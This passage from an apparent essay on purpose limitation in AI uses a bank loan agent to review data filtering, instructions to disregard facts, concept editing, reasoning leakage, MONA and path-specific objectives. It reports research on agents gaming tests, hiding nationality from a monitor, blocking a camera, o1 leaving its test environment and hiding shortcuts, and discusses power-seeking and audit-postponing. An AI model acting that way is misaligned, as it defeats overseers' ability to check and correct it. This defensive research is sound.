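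But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use the missing information if they received it, for instance through a search tool. A loan agent trained without text about cancer could look up the name of a clinic and interpret the results. Filtering therefore works only together with limits on what the system receives during its task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but mentions high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. Filters can both remove harmless text and miss unwanted text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise ordinary documents. It proposes filtering by token, or word fragment, instead. It also reports that GPT-2, an early language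 model, seemed to learn things that weren't in its training data. Its developers had used English documents, but some contained short stretches of French.

The same paper cites two studies which found that models that saw less of some unwanted material in training could be harder to teach to refuse requests about it. This complicates purpose limitation because, by analogy, a loan agent has to know what a cancer clinic is to disregard one. A bank that removes this knowledge may get an agent that can't recognize a medical payment as off limits and treats it as an unusual recurring expense.

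Developers already use purpose to decide what to filter. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers removed categories of personal data that were "unnecessary for the training objective". This resembles data minimisation, but training a general model is such a broad objective that many facts are necessary for it.

### Building a model that knows only its job

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found in *On the creation of narrow AI* that training a model only on what its job requires, which might be a simpler approach, can fail even when that job is all anyone wants it to do.

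Researchers trained networks on an artificial task: given a string of ones and zeros, determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four easy versions used four positions each, and a hard version combined all 16 of those positions. Of 40 networks trained on the easy and hard versions together, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained on the hard version alone learned it, even after two billion examples, probably because a network can build the hard skill from the easy ones but can hardly learn it directly.

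Another approach is to train a broad model and then cut out what the job doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues found that skills are often spread across a network and tangled together. When they removed parts of a network to keep one skill, some of an unrelated skill frequently survived. When they narrowed a language model to Python programming, removing random parts worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, after a little retraining. Adding a penalty during training did separate the skills in an artificial task.

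Michaud and colleagues call that task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad range of text. They also didn't check what their narrowed language models could still do outside Python. In lending, a narrow model is realistic if its input is a form with a few numbers, and banks used such models long before language models existed. A model that must read letters, contracts and bank statements needs broad knowledge of language and daily life, including illness.

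### Hints scattered through the training data

Filters usually look for documents that state or discuss the excluded fact. They are less likely to catch documents that each contain a small, harmless piece of evidence for it.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could assemble such evidence. They invented names for five real cities, including "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on statements giving their distances and directions from known cities. One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance places a city on a circle, two usually leave two candidate locations, and a third settles which is right, so the statements together identify Paris although none names it. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added small errors to the distances.

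Researchers then asked the model which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, without giving it any of the distances. It answered correctly more often than a baseline based on shuffled questions. It had seen no such questions in training, so it had apparently inferred the city's location while learning to predict distances. In other tests, models trained on individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

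These results suggest that models can infer facts that were filtered out, but the hints were plentiful. The model saw about 5,000 statements for each city, all on one subject and in similar wording, whereas real evidence for a censored fact would be sparse and mixed with unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in every comparison they made, so newer models may well be better still.

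*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can explain new observations using facts from earlier training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to answer with 19th-century names for birds began to behave in other contexts as though it lived in the 19th century. The names were evidence of the date, but a filter that searched for explicit statements about the 19th century would have found nothing.

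### How much can follow from little data

In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines how far a much more capable system could go by connecting hints. In a world where people are much cleverer than in ours, the stars begin to change in brightness, and the changes turn out to be a message. By studying it, people come to understand the senders, who think far more slowly, and eventually outwit them.

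Yudkowsky uses the story to support a claim about a superintelligence that reasons perfectly from evidence. He says that if it watched an apple fall through a webcam, it would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still favor Newton's theory. It might even guess general relativity from one frame if it could see how blades of grass bend under their own weight.

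The blogger titotal replied that the pictures don't contain enough evidence. Someone simulating an apple falling in a room would only need to give it a constant downward acceleration. Newton's law, under which all masses attract each other with a force that weakens with distance, is more complicated and explains the pictures no better, and Einstein's theory is even more complicated.

A rough calculation supports titotal. Three frames give three positions, which are just enough to calculate one acceleration but not enough to check that it is constant. Gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre, but over one metre this changes the apple's position by about 0.05 micrometres. If the picture shows a metre in 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre, 20,000 times that change.

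Yudkowsky's defenders answer that an ideal reasoner would consider every possible law, giving simpler ones more weight, rather than start from the apple as a physics student does. They add that the equations of general relativity fit in less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes of data. Critics reply that the reasoner must also work out that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, which takes far more information than the laws of physics. The defence probably succeeds for the literal claim, since a reasoner that considers every law will consider Einstein's. But it would also consider an immense number of wrong laws that fit the frames equally well, so considering the right one is of little use.

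Information theory makes the limit precise. Let Z be the excluded fact, X everything the system receives, and f(X) any conclusion it draws. Then

I(Z; f(X)) ≤ I(Z; X),

where I is again mutual information, in bits. If X contains no information about Z, no amount of intelligence will extract any. A video of a falling rock says almost nothing about human psychology, however clever the viewer. X has to include the system's training as well as its current inputs, though, and for a language model that is a large part of everything people have written. Yudkowsky's superintelligence begins with nearly nothing, while a loan agent begins with knowledge of sick pay and chemotherapy.

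Models trained only on old texts partly test how far a model can infer beyond what it was given. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), summarizing a report from *Nature* for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model trained on text from before 1900. Given the results of experiments with light, the model mostly failed, but it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the quantum theory that followed.

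*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on text from before 1931. That text predated digital computers, yet the model wrote some correct Python programs after seeing a few examples. Zhang reports that it could also sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, probably because some of the old documents had wrong dates or contained later material. Even people who try hard to exclude everything after a certain date find it difficult.

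In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that nobody could have derived general relativity from the few relevant observations of the time. Einstein had to invent a new explanation, and Zahavy thinks language models lack a mechanism for doing so. The failures of the historical models fit this view, but they are weak evidence for it because those models are small and learned from limited text. Zhang reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly by introducing new abstractions. Relying on an exclusion that holds only while AI systems cannot invent new explanations would be unwise.

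### When partial exclusion is good enough

An exclusion doesn't have to be perfect if less accurate inferences do less harm. The bank doesn't want people to be refused loans because they are ill. If the agent's guesses about illness are only slightly better than chance and rarely change a decision, few applicants will be harmed. Similarly, an AI that knows its programmers get tired in the afternoon is less worrying than one that can predict which argument will persuade each of them. But if the excluded fact is a password or a method for making a weapon, one correct inference does all the damage, so an exclusion that usually works is much less useful.

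An agent trained to predict repayment will infer illness only to the extent that this improves its predictions beyond what the permitted inputs allow. A bank can therefore reduce the incentive to infer illness by giving the agent accurate figures for income and spending.

Before relying on a partial exclusion, the bank could train a separate model to predict illness from the agent's inputs, using applicants who had volunteered their medical history. If that model predicted illness well, the exclusion would have failed. If it did badly, a stronger model might still succeed, so the bank would have to repeat the test whenever it upgraded the agent. Counting the inputs wouldn't be enough, because a single yes-or-no field could reveal whether an applicant is ill. When 5% of applicants are ill, that fact carries less than a third of a bit of information on average, and a yes-or-no field can carry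 a full bit.

The bank's safest option is to give the agent only the short form with income, rent and total spending. An applicant on sick pay would then look the same as one on parental leave with the same figures, and both would get the same decision. The agent might still associate a fall in income with illness and mark both down slightly, including the healthy one.

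## Telling or training a reasoner to disregard what it knows

The short form works only if a few numbers are enough for the decision. Suppose an applicant writes to the bank to explain a gap in earnings. The letter gives the salary and start date of a new job, which the agent needs, and mentions in the same sentence that chemotherapy ended the old one. If the agent has to read the letter, the bank can only forbid it to use the diagnosis. Courts often ask judges and jurors to disregard information in the same way, and psychologists have tested how well they do it.

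### What judges could and could not set aside

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave written cases to 265 American judges at training conferences. Some judges read only the admissible facts. Others read the same facts plus information the law required them to ignore, and in most cases they first ruled on whether that information was admissible. The last column of the table leaves out judges who ruled that they could use the information, except in the search case.

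| Information to ignore | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's confidential talk with a lawyer | Ruled for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
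| Plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a defendant revealed after prosecutors promised not to use them | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun that police found in a car | Thought police had grounds to search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused a suspect a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

Judges who excluded the recording of the confidential talk decided much like those who admitted it, though both groups were small. In it, the plaintiff conceded that he had never asked for the film credit he was now suing over. Of the 24 judges who ruled the recording confidential, 29% found for him, compared with 25% of the 12 who admitted it.

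Judges did better with the search and the confession, where the differences could easily be due to chance. (The effect of the fraud conviction was only marginally significant.) But the search experiment had a 20% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points, so the drugs and the gun may have had a modest, undetected influence.

Wistrich and colleagues aren't sure why these two cases were different. Appeal courts review such rulings more closely than awards of damages, which may have made the judges more careful. Judges may also have a rule of thumb for searches, such as distrusting an officer who claims to have smelled drugs, and a fixed rule leaves less room for hindsight. If the second explanation is right, a bank could make illness easier to ignore by giving its agent a formula for affordability instead of asking for an overall impression.

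Perhaps the judges could have ignored the information but chose to do what they thought was just. This might explain the rape case, but it explains the damages poorly, since it's hard to see why justice would require giving a man who lost an arm less money because he had offered to settle cheaply.

### Why a true fact is harder to drop than a false one

Trying to suppress a thought can keep it in mind. When researchers told students not to think of a white bear, the students thought of one more than once a minute. Some people also resist being told what to think, and may give a forbidden fact more weight than before. In an early experiment, mock juries awarded an injured passenger $37,000 on average if they knew that the driver was insured, and $46,000 if the judge had also told them to disregard it. Later studies of such instructions have found everything from this backfire effect to complete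 success.

Even someone who stops thinking about a fact may already have interpreted the other evidence in light of it. Wistrich and colleagues quote a confusing passage about arranging things into piles, which makes sense once the reader learns that it describes washing clothes. The reader can't then go back to being confused. Likewise, a loan officer who has read about the chemotherapy may see a month of low spending as a sign of decline, when it would otherwise have looked like thrift.

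How well people disregard a fact also depends on the reason for excluding it. In one experiment, students rated a teaching assistant out of ten for niceness. Those who heard no gossip about her gave her 9.3, and those who heard gossip gave her 6.6. The rating was 6.7 when the speaker added "I probably shouldn't have told you those things", and 8.1 when the speaker explained that the story was about somebody else.

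Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers found a similar pattern in 1997 with a murder case and a secretly recorded phone call. Among mock jurors, 24% convicted without the recording and 79% convicted with it. When the judge told them to ignore the recording because the police had made it illegally, 55% convicted. When the judge told them to ignore it because it was too unclear to understand, 24% did, the same share as without the recording.

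This is discouraging for purpose limitation, which usually excludes facts that are true and useful. The bank can't tell its agent that the diagnosis is unreliable. It can only give the agent what Raz called an exclusionary reason, much like the one given to the jurors who heard about the illegal recording.

Steblay and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Instructions to disregard evidence did not eliminate its effect on verdicts, though the remaining effect was small. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains the ruling, but telling them that the police obtained evidence illegally seems to help little when that evidence points to guilt. Appeal courts nonetheless keep treating the instruction as a sufficient safeguard, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible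 Evidence?*

### How forensic laboratories handle the problem

Forensic scientists have a related problem, because an examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may be quicker to see a match between two fingerprints. In a small 2006 study, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years earlier. They said the pair came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly declared a match, but told the examiners to ignore this background and look only at the prints. Four of the five reached a different conclusion from their original one.

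The US National Commission on Forensic Science recommended in 2015 that examiners rely only on task-relevant information, which is roughly the information they need to draw conclusions from the physical evidence by correctly applying an accepted method. A fingerprint examiner may need to know what surface a print came from, but not that the suspect confessed.

This test is much stricter than ordinary relevance, and it has a different justification, which is to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A confession is excellent evidence of guilt, and a jury may hear about it. But if the confession has also influenced the fingerprint examiner, the jury will in effect count it once as a confession and again as part of a match that looks independent. A bank that combines its agent's score with a loan officer's separate report could make the same mistake with any fact that both the agent and the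 officer know.

Some information is necessary but can bias an examiner who sees it too early. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print eventually, but seeing it first makes it tempting to find the same features in a smudged print from the crime scene. In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner analyses the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing the suspect's. The examiner can make only limited changes to that analysis afterwards, and has to document them. Someone else, often called a case manager, can know the whole case and decide what the examiner receives and when.

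Wistrich and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for courts, with one judge overseeing settlement talks and another deciding the case. The main drawback is that two judges have to learn about the same dispute.

### Telling a language model to ignore something

Telling a language model to ignore a fact doesn't remove the fact from its input. The model generates its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and each step can draw on everything in the input, including that fact.

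*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports an experiment similar to the one on settlement demands. Eight language models marked answers to questions, sometimes after seeing a random score presented as the result of an earlier evaluation. These scores lowered the marks that seven of the eight models gave, by amounts ranging from trivial to substantial. In one test with GPT-4.1, a warning reduced the estimated effect on accuracy to zero, give or take about five percentage points. The paper still describes leaving the scores out as the more direct safeguard.

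*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gives a less favourable summary of research on the same problem. It reports that an instruction to disregard earlier scores does not remove their effect. It also reports that models often ignore a wrong reference answer, so the effect of misleading information depends heavily on the task and the form the information takes.

Models may find false information easier to reject, as people do. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), researchers planted errors in lawyers' arguments, and models playing judges adopted them in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. But the models had the correct record in front of them and may have remembered the real cases. An accurate reasoner would also reject errors anyway, whereas ignoring a diagnosis means giving up some accuracy.

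Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how models handle true information they are supposed to ignore. They asked models whether to interview job applicants, using pairs of résumés that differed only in details such as a name suggesting the applicant's race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, some of them long and detailed.

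In a simple version of the task, the instructions worked and the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta's page, the gap for the open-weight model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

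The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity on Meta's page was responsible, but removing it made little difference. When the prompt included Meta's details, asking the commercial models to reason before answering closed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that had tested its instructions on the simple version would not have found these gaps.

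These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The fragility is still a reason to test an instruction on real letters and job descriptions instead of short examples.

### Removing the concept from the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. Researchers have found that concepts such as gender often correspond to a particular direction in the space of these vectors. The method, called affine concept editing, has four steps:

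1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and White people, and average the activation vectors for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, with some rescaling, to get a direction u of length 1 that separates the groups.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model is working, replace each activation vector v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

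The term v·u is how far v lies along the direction u. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, then b is 2, and every applicant is moved to 2, including one whose vector measures 2.8. Anything in v at right angles to u stays the same, so the model can still use the applicant's experience and qualifications.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every realistic setting, and usually to below 1. The researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés. Deleting names would not have helped when a résumé signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, where most students are Black. The edit still worked when the researchers removed the names and made that membership the only signal of race.

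On a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the score of the smallest model, Gemma-3 12B, fell by 3.7. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

A bank could try the same thing with illness, using pairs of letters that differ only in their medical details. In principle this could achieve limited admissibility, because the agent could still add up payments to a clinic while its representation of illness stayed at the neutral midpoint. But illness is harder to isolate than the binary categories of race and gender in the study. Sick people often have lower incomes, so the direction for illness might partly represent low income, and removing it would then hide income information the agent needs.

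The edit also removes only what lies along the chosen direction. If the bank kept training the edited agent to predict repayment, the agent might learn to represent illness another way, because that would improve its score. The bank would have to repeat its tests after every round of training.

### Absent from the answer, the reasoning or the computation

A claim that a model "did not use" a fact can mean that the fact is absent from its answer, from its written reasoning, or from the computation that produced the answer. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

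An answer can reveal a fact without stating it. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models the records of three invented people and a rule against telling the user about the other two. Gemma 4 31B never revealed a protected record when the user gave a wrong number and asked for a correction, a trick that worked on some models more than 90% of the time. But in 96% of cases, it correctly told users whether another person was older than they were. When asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't, so a refusal was evidence of a diagnosis.

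Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) told such models to replace personal details in this reasoning with placeholders, such as "age" in brackets for the user's age, but the models almost never did. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning texts contained private data. Usually the model had recalled the detail that someone asked about, even when it then correctly refused to share it.

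Lengthening the reasoning of three of the models from 175 to 1,050 word fragments made their answers about 10 percentage points more private, but private data appeared in the reasoning about 12 points more often. This is a risk because the reasoning sometimes ended up in the answer, and attackers could extract it with a simple request.

Green and colleagues then tried replacing the private details in the finished reasoning before the model wrote its answer. On average, the models' usefulness fell by 8 points and the privacy of their answers rose by only 3. For two models, privacy didn't change, because they took the details from the original prompt, where they were still available, and not from their reasoning.

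The hiring experiment shows the reverse problem, in which a fact affects the decision but never appears in the reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. The model never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning and gave neutral-sounding explanations instead. Similarly, a judge might write a respectable opinion without realizing that a settlement demand had influenced the award.

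Developers can train models to keep private data out of their reasoning. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) found that instructions helped stronger models more, while weaker ones needed further training. Such training protects people whose data might leak, but it gives little evidence of whether the data influence a decision. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Afterward, the model discussed shortcuts openly less often but more often took them without mentioning them.

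A bank that wants to limit how an agent uses a diagnosis can benefit when the agent mentions it. An agent that writes "the applicant has had chemotherapy, which I may not consider" gives an auditor a reason to check the decision. If the bank trains the agent never to write this, the auditor loses that clue, and the diagnosis may still affect the decision. The bank would do better to train the agent on pairs of applications that differ only in whether they include the diagnosis, and reward it for making the same decision on both. This targets the behaviorist kind of compliance, in which the decisions match those of an agent that ignored the fact, but it wouldn't show how the agent reached them.

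### Choosing a method

People and models fail in similar ways, but models are easier to correct. A judge can't forget a confession, and finding a second judge is expensive, whereas a bank can start a fresh copy of its agent in seconds. The bank can also run thousands of paired tests, while Wistrich and colleagues had only around 50 judges per group in their search scenario.

The human and machine evidence both favour keeping the fact from whoever makes the decision. For the letter about the new job, a minimizer could pass on only the salary and start date. An instruction to ignore the diagnosis would take less work, but the hiring study gives little reason to rely on it alone.

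Sometimes the decision-maker needs the whole text, for example to judge whether an explanation for missed payments is believable. The bank could then use a method from forensic laboratories and have the agent record what the applicant can afford before it reads the letter. The bank could allow later changes to that record only for listed reasons, such as a new salary. The diagnosis could still affect how the agent judges the explanation, but the effect would be confined to changes that an auditor can see.

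Concept editing is worth adding when the bank can name the excluded fact, produce good pairs of examples and change the model's internal activity. The last condition rules out most commercial models, because customers use them over the internet without access to their internals. A bank renting such a model would have to rely on separation, instructions and paired tests. If the tests kept showing an effect, the bank would have to stop using the model for that decision.

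## Limiting the means as well as the inputs: narrow objectives

The loan agent can ignore every excluded fact and still grant a second loan to make the first look repaid. To prevent this, the bank has to limit what the agent may do to raise its score.

### Why a narrow purpose allows broad means

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Resources, information and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal, so agents with very different purposes have reasons to seek them.

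Suppose the loan agent handles 1,000 applications a day and nets two repaid loans above break-even per 100 applications, or 20 a day. Access to the application timestamps would raise that to 24. Enough computing power to take on another bank's applications might double it. A ten-day pause for an audit would reduce the agent's total by 200, so any way of postponing the audit with little effort would raise its score.

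All of these steps would pass a test of relevance, because each helps the agent reach its target. They also fit the planning definition of purpose, since the best plan for the target includes postponing the audit, just as the advertising network's best plan included a false warning. The bank could object that its purpose is to judge applicants, and that postponing an audit is not part of judging them. That is a good reason to call the step improper, but the score guides the agent's search, so someone at the bank would have to notice the step and forbid it.

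The same reasoning may apply to an AI that only gives advice. *Tools want to become agents* considers an AI whose task is to find the best plan within its controller's resources. The AI is one of those resources, and an unusually effective one, so the best plan will often use it. A bank that asked for a plan to reduce defaults might receive one that gave the AI control of lending.

Some AI systems have already taken steps that were not obviously part of their tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and how another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The site accompanies a book about the dangers of advanced AI, so it selects striking cases, but the tasks in both cases were modest.

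### Limited tasks and limited models of people

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving a powerful AI limited tasks instead of open-ended goals. His example in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) is an AI that can "paint all cars pink" without going on to fill everything within its reach with pink cars. In *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, a goal counts as a task if the agent can't keep improving the result by putting in more effort.

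The goal "maximize the number of repaid loans" fails this test. "Decide this application by Friday" passes, and an agent with that goal would have little reason to postpone next month's audit. "Be as certain as possible about this application" fails because one more check always adds a little certainty, so the bank would have to say how much certainty is enough.

Giving an AI a limited goal also doesn't limit every part of it. Arbital notes that some process inside it might still try to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky argues that gaining more power is useful in so many places that designers would have to prevent it in all of them, and that an AI may be able to derive a forbidden ability from its more general ones. He advises against running a dangerous search and trying to ensure that it returns the right answer, and recommends not running the search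 instead.

The behaviorist genie applies this advice to thinking about people. "Genie" is Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out orders, and "behaviorist" alludes to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about people's inner lives. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that may understand physical objects and technology in depth but may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. The restriction is meant to make manipulation harder and to stop the AI from simulating people in so much detail that the simulations are conscious.

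The loan agent could work under a mild version of this rule. It has to predict whether applicants will repay their loans, and a formula based on income and debts is a very crude model of a person. But it doesn't need to predict which explanation would satisfy the auditor.

The general version is a form of epistemic exclusion, so it would be just as hard to build and maintain. According to a comment on the Arbital page, developers would probably not accept such a large loss of usefulness. The commenter also argues that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, it would already be deeply flawed, and the flaw would probably show up in another way.

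### Removing the credit for a causal route

Designers can change what an agent gains from acting in a particular way, instead of limiting its thoughts. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) do this using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for the agent's actions, its utility (the score it maximizes) and other relevant facts. Arrows show which nodes directly influence which others, and the arrows never form a loop.

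The diagram for the borrower who is about to default has two routes from the agent's action to its score:

- approve the second loan → the second loan is repaid or not → score
- approve the second loan → the bank's record of the first loan → score

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a fact if it could change its score by controlling that fact separately from everything else its action affects. A diagram allows such an incentive only if some chain of arrows runs from the action through the fact to the score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on such a chain.

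Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective removes the credit for effects that pass through the delicate part. Let a be an action, ā a default action, and Z(a) the delicate state that would follow from a. An ordinary agent maximizes the expected value of

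U(a, Z(a)),

where U is the score. An agent with a path-specific objective maximizes the expected value of

U(a, Z(ā)).

It evaluates each action as though the delicate state would develop as it would have after the default action.

Suppose the second loan will probably go bad and has an expected value of −3 points, while changing the first loan's record from "defaulted" to "repaid" adds 5. The ordinary agent approves the second loan, because −3 + 5 = 2 and refusing scores 0. If the record is the delicate state and refusal is the default action, the agent instead evaluates approval with the record fixed at "defaulted", as it would be after a refusal. Approval then scores −3, so the agent refuses.

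The researchers tested the idea in a small simulation in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into a river without penalty. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10 points. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long path, because the short one earns nothing if the person is assumed to stay there.

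This does not forbid the agent to use the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path. Likewise, if a relative paid off the borrower's first loan, the loan agent could take that into account.

In a second simulation, a recommendation system learned which articles users would click on, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. But the preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even with random recommendations. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and admit that it is hard to prove.

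The bank would also need to know what would have happened after the default action. This is easy for a borrower who has already run out of money, but over many steps the designers generally can't learn it from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions.

### Optimizing one step at a time

The second loan raises the agent's score only because the agent's training gives it credit for what happens later. MONA, or myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes that credit. It is a method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i that maximizes the expected value of

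rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where r and γ are the rewards and the discount factor, as in the hospital model. MONA maximizes only

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. The overseer judges how much the step seems likely to help with the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's tendency to take that step, using only the immediate reward and the overseer's judgment.

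The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps make sense to the overseer. An overseer who considered the second loan unaffordable would immediately give it a low rating, and the later "repaid" entry on the first loan would not add to the agent's reward.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its code was better.

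Another setting closely resembles the loan agent. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent could therefore score better by conveying nationality in the rewrite without the monitor detecting it.

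The ordinarily trained agent learned to do this through its choice of words. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. For an English teacher with identical finances, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The agent's performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent performed the same after the change and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

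This is good evidence that limiting the means can help keep an excluded fact out. Deleting the fact and monitoring the text had both failed because the agent benefited from getting around them. A bank that rewarded its minimizer for the accuracy of later loan decisions would create much the same incentive.

The monitor seems to have had little effect. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained agent still hid nationality in its wording. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it.

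The overseer's approval must not depend on what the action achieves. In a further test, the researchers calculated approval by passing each rewrite to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checking whether the copy decided correctly. The agent then learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, even with MONA in use.

The remaining setting was a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent could block the camera with a box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the published data to confirm that one type of ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under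 the perfect overseer. The training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The result therefore leaves open whether imperfect overseers are good enough.

MONA doesn't prevent bad behaviour that pays off within one step. The loan agent could still write a misleading explanation that wins the overseer's approval. MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake at first but turned out to be brilliant. For this reason, they recommended MONA for the systems of early 2025 only where people can't tolerate even rare, well-hidden failures. Lending under a legal ban on using nationality might be such a case.

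### Separating what is allowed from what works best

MONA and path-specific objectives both change what an agent learns to want. GRACE leaves the agent as it is and puts it inside a larger system. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that most AI agents combine moral limits and the pursuit of goals in a single process, so nobody can tell which of the two produced a decision. They divide the work among three modules:

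- A moral module uses explicit logical rules to work out which kinds of action are permissible, and for what reasons.
- A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, looks for the most effective action of a permitted kind.
- A guard checks each action and blocks those that are not permitted.

A person or committee can correct the moral module by specifying which action was wrong, why it was wrong and what the agent should have done. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist that must usually keep a patient's secrets but may have to act if the patient is in danger.

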